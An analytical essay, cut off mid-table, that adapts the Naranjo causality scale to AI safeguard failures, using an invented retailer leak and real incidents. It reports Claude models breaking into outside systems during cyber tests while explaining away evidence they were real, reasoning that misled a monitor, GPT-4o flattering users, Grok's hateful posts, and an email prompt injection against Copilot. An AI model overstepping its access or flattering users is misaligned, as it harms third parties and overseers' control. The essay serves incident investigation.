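Most of the Naranjo scale's ten questions have a counterpart for AI safeguards, though several change meaning. The adaptation below is only an illustration, because nobody has tested it on real incidents and Naranjo and colleagues chose the point values for drugs.

The main change is that an investigator tests a failed safeguard by supplying one that works, whereas a doctor tests a suspected drug by taking it away. Dechallenge therefore means repairing the safeguard to see whether the harm stops, and rechallenge means restoring the old version in a test to see whether the harm returns. Switching off the whole AI system does not count as a dechallenge, because the harm would stop no matter which safeguard was at fault.

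In an invented example, an online furniture retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions. A man asks about a late sofa, and the agent's reply includes the name and address of a woman who ordered the same one. He drives to her house to collect his sofa, and she complains to the retailer. Two safeguards should have prevented the leak. The developer had trained the agent's model to keep personal details private, and an output filter checks every reply against a list of customers' addresses and blocks those that contain another customer's address. The woman had opened her account only a week earlier, and the filter is the suspected safeguard because its list was a month out of date and lacked her address.

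### The ten questions

| Naranjo criterion | Question about the safeguard | Evidence | Where the analogy breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | Has this safeguard failed in this way elsewhere? | Published tests, suppliers' warnings | A drug stays the same, but an update can add or remove a weakness |
| 2. Timing | Did the safeguard fail before the harm began? | Times of the failure and the harm | The answer is almost always yes |
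| 3. Dechallenge | Does repairing the safeguard stop the harm? | Tests of the repaired version, incident rates after the repair | The investigator adds a protection instead of removing a cause |
| 4. Rechallenge | Does restoring the old version bring the harm back? | Tests of the old version | One experiment can answer this and question 3 |
| 5. Alternative causes | Could something else have caused the harm even if the safeguard had worked? | Records of other routes to the harm | Other failed safeguards are often joint causes, not alternatives |
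| 6. Placebo | Does an irrelevant edit have the same effect as the repair? | Tests after such an edit | A placebo replaces the drug, but the edit replaces the repair |
| 7. Toxic level | Was the safeguard operating beyond its known limits? | Records of traffic or of the length of inputs | Many safeguards have no known limit |
| 8. Dose | Does the harm become rarer as the safeguard becomes stricter? | Tests at several settings | Some safeguards can only be on or off |
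| 9. Earlier reaction in the same patient | Has the safeguard failed similarly in this company's system? | The company's logs, including near misses | Many companies run identical software, so this overlaps with question 1 |
| 10. Objective confirmation | Do records confirm the harmful output? | Logs of the system's outputs | A computer can record every output, whereas medical evidence is often missing |

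Earlier reports are weaker evidence about a safeguard than about a drug. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) observe in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that most AI models are vulnerable to most attacks, and that it is hard to tell whether an incident with one model could happen with another. If any published weakness in a similar filter earned the point for earlier reports, nearly every filter would get it. An assessor should therefore require a report of the same defect in the same version of the safeguard.

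Timing is even less useful to an assessor. The interval between a dose and a reaction can count for or against a drug, but a filter can fail only after the chatbot has produced a reply, a fraction of a second before the customer receives it. The answer to question 2 is "no" only in unusual cases, such as that of the hardware shop's customer if he had already mixed the drain cleaners when the chatbot replied. An assessor learns more from whether incidents of this kind began after someone changed the safeguard. If the retailer's leaks began in the week it stopped updating the address list, that would be evidence against the filter.

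Question 5, on alternative causes, is the easiest to answer wrongly. The model's training also failed, because the agent wrote the address in its reply. But that failure could not have caused the leak by itself, since a working filter would have blocked the reply. The two failures are joint causes, or slices of the same Rothman pie. An alternative cause would be a complete pie that doesn't contain the filter's failure. If an assessor treated every other failed safeguard as an alternative cause, each safeguard's score would lose a point, and a company could weaken the case against all of them by letting several fail at once.

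The leak at the retailer does have a possible alternative cause. That week, the retailer's mailing system sent some delivery notices to the wrong customers. If the man received the woman's notice, he could have learned her address without the agent.

For the same reason, an assessor should not rank safeguards by their scores, although assessors use the Naranjo scale to rank suspected drugs this way. If two safeguards in series both failed, both can deserve the top rating.

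### Replay

Investigators of AI incidents can replay an incident, which means running its recorded inputs again with the system either unchanged or changed in one component. This is their main advantage over doctors, because it can bring them much closer to seeing what would have happened otherwise. A doctor can never see what would have happened to the same patient on the same day without the drug. By the time of a rechallenge, when the drug is given again, the patient may have recovered from another illness or started a new treatment.

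To replay the leak, the investigator copies the retailer's system as it was on the day, with the same model, instructions, filter and settings, and sends the copy the man's recorded messages. When the agent looks up an order, it receives the answer that the real order system gave at the time. The investigator then repeats the conversation many times. Nothing carries over between runs as long as the copy starts afresh each time.

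Restoring a faulty safeguard in a copy of the system is much safer than giving a patient a suspected drug again, because nobody receives the address it leaks. This holds only if the copy has no connection to real customers or the internet. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during tests.

Suppose the investigator runs the conversation 200 times with each of three versions of the filter:

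| Version of the filter | Runs that leaked the address | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 46 of 200 | 23% |
| Repaired, with an up-to-date list | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Old, with an irrelevant edit | 45 of 200 | 22.5% |

The irrelevant edit serves as the placebo. The investigator rewords the message that customers see when the filter blocks a reply, then installs the edited filter in the same way as the repaired one. This edit made practically no difference to the leaks. If they had also become rare after it, the new list would not be the explanation. Restarting the filter might have cleared a temporary fault, for example.

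The repair reduced the leak rate by 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 27. If the two filters were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a billion experiments. The excess fraction is (23 − 2)/23, or 91%, with an interval of about 76% to 97%.

This 91% is more informative than an excess fraction from a company's incident statistics, because the inputs come from this incident and only the filter differs. It is also the chance that the repaired filter would have prevented this leak, if the repair never causes a leak that the old filter would have stopped. That assumption is reasonable here because the retailer only added addresses to a list.

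A shorter test is to give the repaired filter the exact reply that the man received. If the filter always treats the same text the same way, one run shows whether it would have blocked that reply. This test comes closest to the but-for test, but it omits the possibility that, after a block, the agent might have written a second reply that got through. The full replay includes such second attempts, so a careful investigator would do both.

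Someone also has to decide which of the 600 runs contain a leak. This is easy for a complete address but harder for a street name alone or for advice that is only slightly dangerous. The investigator can reduce bias by writing down the rule beforehand and giving the replies to a rater who does not know which filter was in use.

### What can mislead a replay

A small number of runs can mislead because models choose their words partly at random. The agent leaked the address in only 23% of runs with the old filter, so a single run without a leak after the filter is repaired is weak evidence that the repair worked. That result has a probability of 98% if the repair works as well as it did in the experiment and 77% if it does nothing, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Twenty runs without a leak would be much stronger evidence, since they would occur only about 0.5% of the time if the repair did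 nothing.

Rare failures take many more runs to detect. If a harmful reply gets through in one run out of 10,000, the investigator needs about 30,000 runs with the old filter to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The system's random choices must also be free to vary between runs. Some systems let users fix these choices with a number called a seed, and 200 runs with the same seed may all produce the same reply.

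A changed model can hide the effect of a safeguard. Suppose the supplier replaces the retailer's model before the test, and the new model leaks the address in only 3% of runs with the old filter. The investigator might see 6 leaks in 200 runs with the old filter and 1 with the repaired filter. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the investigator might wrongly clear the filter. The opposite error is to compare the old filter on the old model with the repaired filter on the new one. The investigator would then attribute the new model's improvement to the repair.

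Missing context can have a similar effect. If the log doesn't include the order records that the agent retrieved, the woman's address never enters the replay, and the agent can't leak it whichever version of the filter is running. So if the harm never recurs with the old safeguard, the replay is inconclusive.

Even a complete recording covers only what happened. If the repaired filter blocks the first reply, the agent may look up a different order, and the log does not contain the result of that lookup or what the man would have typed next. The investigator has to end the run there or make up the rest. This matters most for deliberate attacks. Replay can show that a repaired safeguard would have stopped the recorded attempt, but a blocked attacker may well try something else.

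Companies often make several repairs at once after an incident. Suppose the retailer had updated the filter's address list and also instructed the agent never to mention addresses, and the leaks had fallen from 46 to 4. The investigator would have to test each change alone. If there were 44 leaks with the new list alone and 5 with the new instruction alone, almost all the improvement would have come from the instruction, and the leak would be poor evidence against the filter.

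Testing each repair alone is not always enough. At the accountancy firm whose agent sent the tax records by two routes, only a test with both permission limits repaired would show that they mattered. Changes can also do harm in combination. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI thought might have resulted from several changes that had each looked beneficial. Each added repair doubles the number of combinations to test. Five repairs have 32 combinations, which would take 6,400 runs at 200 runs each.

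A repair may also be too narrow. If the retailer had added only this woman's address to the list, the replay would show few leaks or none, although the filter would still miss everyone else who had joined that month. The result would correctly show that blocking her address would have prevented this incident, but it would be no evidence that the filter now works. To test the filter, the investigator has to replay the conversation with other new customers' orders and with differently worded questions.

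A filter that blocks every reply would leak nothing, so the tests should include ordinary conversations to check that harmless replies still reach customers. The fairest comparison is with a filter that does what the retailer's filter was supposed to do, since almost any safeguard would have prevented the harm if it had been strict enough.

### Scoring the leak

An investigator could score the retailer's filter at three stages, using Naranjo's own points:

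| Question | Logs only | After replay | After excluding other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Timing | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Repair | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Restoring the old version | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 5. Alternative causes | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Irrelevant edit | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 7. Known limits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Strictness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Earlier failure at this company | 0 | 0 | 0 |
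| 10. Objective confirmation | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 3, possible | 7, probable | 10, definite |

At the first stage, the investigator has only the logs and the supplier's documents. The supplier had warned that this version of the filter misses customers who are not on the list, which adds 1 point. The logs show that the filter passed the reply before the man set out, which adds 2, and they contain the reply itself, which adds 1. The misdirected delivery notices could also explain how he got the address, which subtracts 1. The total is 3, which falls in the "possible" category.

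The replay adds 4 points because leaks became rare with the repaired filter, were common when the investigator restored the old one, and did not decrease with the irrelevant edit. This raises the total to 7, which is in the "probable" range.

The investigator then examines the mailing system's records. The man's delivery notice contained only his own details, and he confirms that he read the woman's address in the chat. The records contain no other possible source for it. The answer to question 5 changes from "yes" to "no", which changes that question's score from −1 to +2. The total is now 10, which is rated "definite".

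The evidence behind the intermediate rating depends on which check the investigator does first. If the investigator had checked the mailing records first and never run a replay, the total would have been 6, which is also "probable". After only the replay, "probable" means that a repaired filter prevented most leaks in a test, but the address could still have come from another source. After only the records check, it would mean that no other source remained, but nobody had tested whether a working filter would have helped. A reader who saw only the rating could not tell which the investigator had established.

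Questions 3 and 4 together give 3 points for what is effectively one comparison. In medicine, a rechallenge adds a great deal of evidence because patients can recover by themselves. A filter does not recover by itself between runs, and the investigator can test the two versions in either order or at the same time. Removing the point for question 3 would not change any of the three ratings here, but it could lower the rating of a case just above a boundary.

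The points also do not reflect the size of the effect. If the repaired filter had leaked the address in 30 of 200 runs instead of 4, an assessor could still have answered "yes" to question 3, even though the excess fraction would have been only 35%. An investigator who has run a replay should therefore report the rates as well as the score.

A safeguard with complete logs gets the 3 points for timing and confirmation almost automatically. Suppose the retailer also had a profanity filter that checked the same reply and let it through. An assessor working from the logs would give that filter the same 3 points, minus 1 for the delivery notices. Its total of 2 would make it a "possible" cause of the leak, although it was never meant to catch addresses. The investigator can prevent this by scoring only safeguards that were supposed to stop this kind of harm.

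Naranjo's bands don't carry over well to AI incidents. An incident with good logs starts with 3 points for timing and confirmation, which already puts it in the "possible" band, and it needs only 2 more to reach "probable". These points are harder to earn with drugs because reports often lack the treatment dates, as Heckmann and colleagues found. A scale designed for safeguards could require timing and confirmation before scoring a case, much as RUCAM excludes liver injuries that began before the first dose. It could then award points mainly for replay results and the search for other causes.

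### Records and access

All of this requires the company to have kept the right records. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators of AI agents need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

They recommend a separate log of inputs and outputs for each component, including filters and other guardrails. A log of the retailer's chat would show only that the address leaked. The filter's own log could show whether the filter examined the reply, crashed or never ran, and each case needs a different repair.

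To replay an incident, the investigator needs everything the model received, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the customer's messages, and whatever the agent's tools returned. Ezell and colleagues also list the exact versions of the model and the system, the seed, and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the outputs vary. They recommend recording the state of tools before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. A log of changes to the model and the surrounding software helps investigators tell whether a recent update introduced the problem.

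Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. An investigator might find a passage in which the agent mistakes the woman's order for the man's, and could use it to decide what to test. But Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its output, so it can't substitute for a replay.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the lack of public information with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. From public sources, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's software had neither caught the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output, but not whether the model had failed to detect that the instructions were malicious or had detected it and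 followed them anyway. They write that to settle this and assess the fix, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning, and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

Some reporting schemes now record safeguards. Bieringer and colleagues propose a standard description for AI security incidents, which ETSI, a European standards organisation, has chosen as the basis for a reporting standard. It has fields for the exact model version, the system prompt where relevant, and the security measures that were in place but did not prevent the incident. An investigator could use these fields to list the suspected safeguards and begin setting up a replay. The scheme does not yet cover AI agents, and early reviewers complained that it requires information that reporters don't have or don't want to share outside their company.

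Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters mark each answer in a first report as known, estimated or unknown. The same labels would help with causality scales. For example, the filter's score of 0 on question 9 could mean that the retailer searched its logs and found no earlier leak, or that nobody looked.

Records may also be deleted before anyone needs them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. If the woman had complained five weeks after the leak, a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted. Such complaints are common. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors,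 reported 38.3% of incidents.

Keeping everything for longer would create privacy risks. The retailer's logs contain the addresses that its filter is supposed to protect, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names. Ezell and colleagues suggest a limited default storage period, which a company can extend when it needs to investigate, and longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

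Access is also a problem because one company rarely controls the whole system. The retailer may have its own filter's logs but depend on a supplier for the model. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the retailer can test the filter on the recorded reply but can't replay the conversation. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose secure arrangements that let investigators examine the original model and its software, for example at the developer's offices.

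### Repairs during an official investigation

A repair can both stop further harm and destroy evidence. Paragraph 6 of *Article 73* of the EU's AI Act addresses both effects. It requires the provider to investigate and take corrective action "without delay" after reporting a serious incident, and to inform the authorities before altering a system under investigation.

Updating the list in a live filter could be both the corrective action and the alteration. The paragraph restricts only investigations that involve altering the system, so a provider might argue that it doesn't cover a simple repair. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is broader and requires notification of any change that could harm the assessment. Its examples include software updates, edited logs, changed settings, replaced hardware, disabled monitoring tools and overwritten training data.

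The provider only has to inform the authorities. Neither text requires it to wait for their approval, so it could apparently notify them and repair the filter on the same day. It can notify them before it understands the cause, because Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report.

Notifying the authorities of a repair does not preserve the evidence, because they can't test the old filter unless someone has kept it. The provider can avoid most of the conflict by saving a complete copy of the system and its logs, informing the authorities, repairing the live system and then running replays on the copy. Experiments on the copy don't alter the live system, so they should not need prior notification, although the draft does not discuss copies.

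Evidence can also disappear without a deliberate change. Automatically deleting logs after 30 days makes an incident harder to reconstruct, which is one of the draft's tests for an alteration. A provider would therefore be wise to suspend automatic deletion as soon as it learns of an incident. Paragraph 6 applies only to the provider of the high-risk system. If a company sells recruitment software built on another firm's model, that firm might retire the version involved in the incident during the investigation, so the company would need a contract that lets it keep using that version.

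Providers of high-risk systems have until at least December 2027 to arrange this, but they have few technical standards to follow so far. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, last updated in October 2026), only one of the harmonised standards the Commission requested for these systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management.

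## Four incidents assessed

The investigator of the furniture retailer's leak had complete logs and a copy of the system. Outsiders assessing a real incident usually have only what the company has published and what emerges in court. The four ratings below are based on such material and use the adapted questions with Naranjo's points. They are illustrative, and another assessor could reasonably score several answers differently.

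### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. On the night of Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

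OpenAI later gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), a programmer who had called the first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

OpenAI blamed a weakened safeguard in its training process. During reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring responses. OpenAI thought that its primary signal had been limiting flattery and that the update had weakened this signal's influence. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable replies. Other changes involved memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

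The timing fits, since the flattery became obvious within two days of the release, and the model certainly produced it. The rollback is a dechallenge, but a poor one for this suspect. OpenAI had edited the system prompt the night before, which makes the rollback's effect harder to isolate, as when a doctor starts a treatment on the day a patient stops a drug. More importantly, the rollback reversed every change in the update at once, so it is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery but does very little to show which part.

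The rating therefore depends on how narrowly an assessor defines the suspect. The update as a whole scores 6, or "probable": 2 for timing, 1 for the rollback, 2 for the lack of any plausible cause outside it and 1 for the recorded outputs. The weakened reward signal scores 2, or "possible". It gets the same 3 points for timing and records but none for the rollback, and it loses a point because another change, such as the memory feature, might explain the flattery. OpenAI had seen that feature worsen flattery in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

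OpenAI could test the signal by training several versions of the model, each without one of the changes. This takes much more compute than replaying a conversation. OpenAI reported no such experiment and described its explanation as an early assessment.

The release review also failed. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged flattery, but it had no release test for it. Results from its other tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The review is a second safeguard in series rather than an alternative cause, because users would not have received the update if OpenAI had held it back. It is less certain that a flattery test would have changed the decision, because OpenAI overrode the expert testers' warning.

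All of this concerns only the flattery, not any injury. OpenAI mentioned risks to mental health but did not describe anyone the update had harmed. To link the update to one user's breakdown, an assessor would have to do a second assessment using that user's history.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot that afternoon and published an apology and an explanation on 12 July.

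xAI wrote that a software update late on 7 July had added obsolete instructions to the bot's prompt, where they stayed for about 16 hours. It singled out three lines. The first told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, the second to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made the bot echo hateful posts when it should have refused to.

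Here the suspected cause is something the company added by mistake, so the case resembles a drug reaction more closely than most safeguard failures do. The safeguard that failed was xAI's control over changes to the prompt. It had also failed in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised stricter reviews.

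xAI wrote that it had found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, the tester removes one component at a time and checks whether the behaviour changes. Done properly, this provides both a dechallenge and a rechallenge. But xAI did not give the number of runs, the posts it used or the rate of hateful replies with and without each line. Readers can't tell whether removing the lines reduced hateful replies from 20% to zero or only from 20% to 12%. Nor can they tell whether any one line was enough by itself.

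Another possible explanation is a different line that xAI had added to Grok's published prompt a few days earlier, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted this line on 8 July. On 6 July, the day before the suspected update, the news site TechCrunch reported that Grok was making claims about Jewish executives in Hollywood. The update can't have caused those claims, although the most extreme posts came after it.

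The bot's later behaviour doesn't help to decide between these explanations. Disabling the bot would have stopped the posts whatever their cause, and any change after 9 July could be due to Grok 4, the new model xAI released that day.

The control over prompt changes scores 2 for timing, 1 for the failure in May and 1 for the public posts, and loses 1 for the rival explanation. Its total of 3 rates as "possible". The evidence for the ablations is one sentence in a statement by xAI, the company under suspicion. An assessor who accepted it would add 3 points, raising the total to 6, or "probable".

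### The Claude intrusions during security tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that four of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises built by a partner company, Irregular. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. The four incidents comprised seven runs, the earliest in January 2026.

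In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developer intends. This judgement relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real systems as part of a simulation. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic still called the misconfiguration the proximate cause, but added that the models had also failed by explaining away evidence that the systems were real or by recklessly continuing despite it. Anthropic admitted that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from its written reasoning.

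The two main suspected safeguards are thus the isolation of the test network and the models' training, which act in series. Isolation is the simpler of the two. Anthropic thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the network had been closed. The only alternative is that a model would have broken out of a closed network, as OpenAI's models did before they breached Hugging Face, but the Claude models used an open path. Isolation scores 2 for timing, 2 for the absence of an alternative cause, 1 because it had already failed in January and 1 for the transcripts. The total of 6, or "probable", seems too low for a nearly certain cause. The scale gives points for experiments, but nobody needed one to show that a closed network blocks access to the internet.

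The evidence on the models' training comes mostly from replays. Anthropic restarted models from selected points in the transcripts, edited what they saw and checked what they did next:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | Almost no change in behaviour |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that a host was on the public internet | Abandoned its original plan in every replay |
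| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the exercise's limits, as the latest message | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Engaged with the target in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Engaged in 23%, mostly only to read |
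| Internal research model | Permission to abandon the task without penalty | Gave up in every replay, soon after losing its intended target |

The models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 acknowledged that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, so proof that the company was real had little effect and a notice about permission had a large one. With Mythos 5, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replies noting this possibility from about 11% to 88% at one point in the transcript, but the model went ahead about as often as before.

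These edits also make the design of the exercises a suspected cause, because the original prompts set no limits on where the models could search. In July Anthropic thought clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The replays cast some doubt on this, because a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns and the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. However, the replays began when the model was already pursuing its plan, and limits stated at the start might have worked better.

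To assess the training itself, an investigator has to change the model but keep the transcript the same. Anthropic did this at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, and a newer model, Mythos 5.1, in about 85%. If we treat the newer model as the repaired safeguard, the excess fraction is (77 − 15)/77, or 81%. But these replays covered only one turn. In full simulations of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, which gives an excess fraction of 60%. In every run with a harmful action, the model also treated the situation as fake in some way in its reasoning, which was correct in these simulations.

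The newer model also differs from the old one in many ways besides its training in caution. A cleaner comparison used the released version of Mythos 5 and another version that had the same early training but then practised on more tasks that reward a model for accepting legitimate limits. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the version with more practice averaged about 2.8 and the released version averaged 4.1. Anthropic found no single root cause. It had left some early tasks of this kind out of the released version's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake.

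In July Anthropic had also stressed that its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping it, the chance of it stopping within 100 actions would be 43% (1 − 0.945^10), but if the decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

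In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own tests, so no failure of isolation was involved. But the model still took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) also concluded that failures of alignment had contributed to the incident. The model's training could therefore fail without any misconfiguration.

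For the Mythos 5 incident, training scores 1 for the similar failure at AISI, 2 for timing, 3 for the replays with old and new models, 2 for the absence of an alternative cause and 1 for the transcript. The total of 9 is just enough for "definite". An assessor who refused to treat a different model as a repair would subtract 3 points, which would return the rating to "probable".

Training scored higher than isolation only because Anthropic ran experiments on it, so the gap doesn't make it the more important cause.

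Anthropic had also switched off some safeguards, as is usual in tests of what a model can do. Its misuse filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so their absence passes the but-for test. That absence belongs on the list of failures only if some standard required filters during such tests. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% after Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning. The reasoning that justified the intrusion also misled the monitor, so the two safeguards were not independent.

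Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that made the models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, but METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent researchers to conduct or review such inquiries in general. One reason to involve them is that first impressions can be wrong in either direction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone does not prove misalignment, because closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. In this case, closer study replaced a fairly benign explanation with a worse one.

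### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

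The family therefore blames at least two safeguards: the training that should make ChatGPT respond safely to a suicidal user, and the monitoring that detected danger without leading to any action. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training may degrade. The adapted scale includes a question about whether a safeguard was operating beyond a known limit, which applies here because the conversation lasted many months.

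In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. It argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had reported increasing his dose of a medicine that carries a warning about suicidal thoughts in young people. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of conversation, in which, he said, ChatGPT encouraged Raine and offered to write a suicide note.

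Long-standing suicidal thoughts are the strongest alternative cause. The medicine is another, and a drug safety specialist could assess it with the original Naranjo scale. Neither rules out ChatGPT as a contributing cause. A person can be at high risk for years and still die because of something that happened in the last week. In that case, the illness and the chatbot's replies are joint causes.

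A replay could answer part of the question. With the complete logs and the same version of the model, an investigator could find out how often it gives the harmful replies and whether a repaired version would give safe ones. No replay can show what Raine would have done after reading a safe reply. The probability that a working safeguard would have prevented the death is

P = r × q,

where r is the probability that it would have replaced the harmful replies with safe ones, and q is the probability that he would then have lived. Suppose a replay put r at 95%. If reasonable experts placed q anywhere between 10% and 70%, P would lie between about 10% and 67%. More replays would make r more precise but would hardly narrow that range. In a conversation that lasted months, even r is difficult to estimate, because a different reply in the first week would have changed what he wrote afterwards.

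The training scores 2 for timing, 1 for the known limit and 1 for the logs, and loses 1 for the alternative causes. The total is 3, which rates as "possible". Counting OpenAI's admission as an earlier report of the same failure would raise the total to 4, which is still "possible", but it would count one fact twice.

No jury had heard the Raine case when OpenAI filed its answer. Lawsuits against the company have multiplied since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints about various matters that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought in mid-October 2026 alone. A verdict in the Raine case would decide whether OpenAI is liable, which a settlement would leave undecided, but neither would by itself provide new evidence about q.

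### The evidence behind press reports

The Raine case is unusually well documented. Most readers learn about psychiatric harm from chatbots through news stories, which Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed. They found 71 articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026, and coded the evidence in 61 of the articles:

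| Main evidence in the article | Articles |
|---|---|
| Chat logs or screenshots | 34 (56%) |
| Family testimony | 8 (13%) |
| Lawsuit or complaint | 7 (11%) |
| Several sources | 4 (7%) |
| Police or medical documents | 1 (under 2%) |
| Other or unknown | 7 (11%) |

These are shares of articles, not of cases, so a death that many newspapers covered counts many times. The gap between the first row and the fifth still matters, because a chat log can confirm what the chatbot wrote and when, but an assessor needs medical or police records to judge what else was happening in the person's life. The log therefore answers the questions on timing and objective confirmation. Screenshots are weaker evidence than full logs because somebody has chosen which parts to show.

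Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned alternative causes, and 38 didn't report whether the person had a history of mental illness. Chung and colleagues coded the interval between the chatbot's use and the harm as within 48 hours in 20 articles and as unknown in 25. An assessor with only a typical article would give points for timing and for the log, mark most other answers "unknown" and arrive at "possible", as happens with incomplete drug reports.

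Lawsuits also influence which cases become known. They appeared in 42 of the 45 articles for which the reviewers had data on legal action. As Chung and colleagues note, a lawsuit gives journalists a clear story and often chat transcripts. The best-documented cases are therefore likely to be those in which a death or serious harm led a family to sue, and the family's lawyers chose the transcript excerpts.

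Even a complete log can leave the direction of cause and effect unclear. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) consider it equally plausible that already vulnerable people turn to intensive chatbot use, which then worsens their condition. Drug safety has the same problem when a patient takes a painkiller for the first symptoms of an undiagnosed disease and the painkiller is later blamed for the disease. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her logs showed that a chatbot had encouraged the belief and told her she was not crazy. She had also slept too little and was taking a prescribed stimulant. The log is good evidence of what the chatbot said, but it can't separate the effect of those replies from the effects of sleep loss and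 the stimulant.

### What separated strong ratings from weak ones

The illustrative scores for the five suspected safeguards are below. The questions on irrelevant edits and strictness are omitted because every safeguard scored 0 on them.

| Question | GPT-4o: reward signal | Grok: control of prompt changes | Claude: network isolation | Claude Mythos 5: training | Raine: ChatGPT's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
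| 1. Same failure elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Timing | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Restoring the old version | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 5. Alternative causes | −1 | −1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
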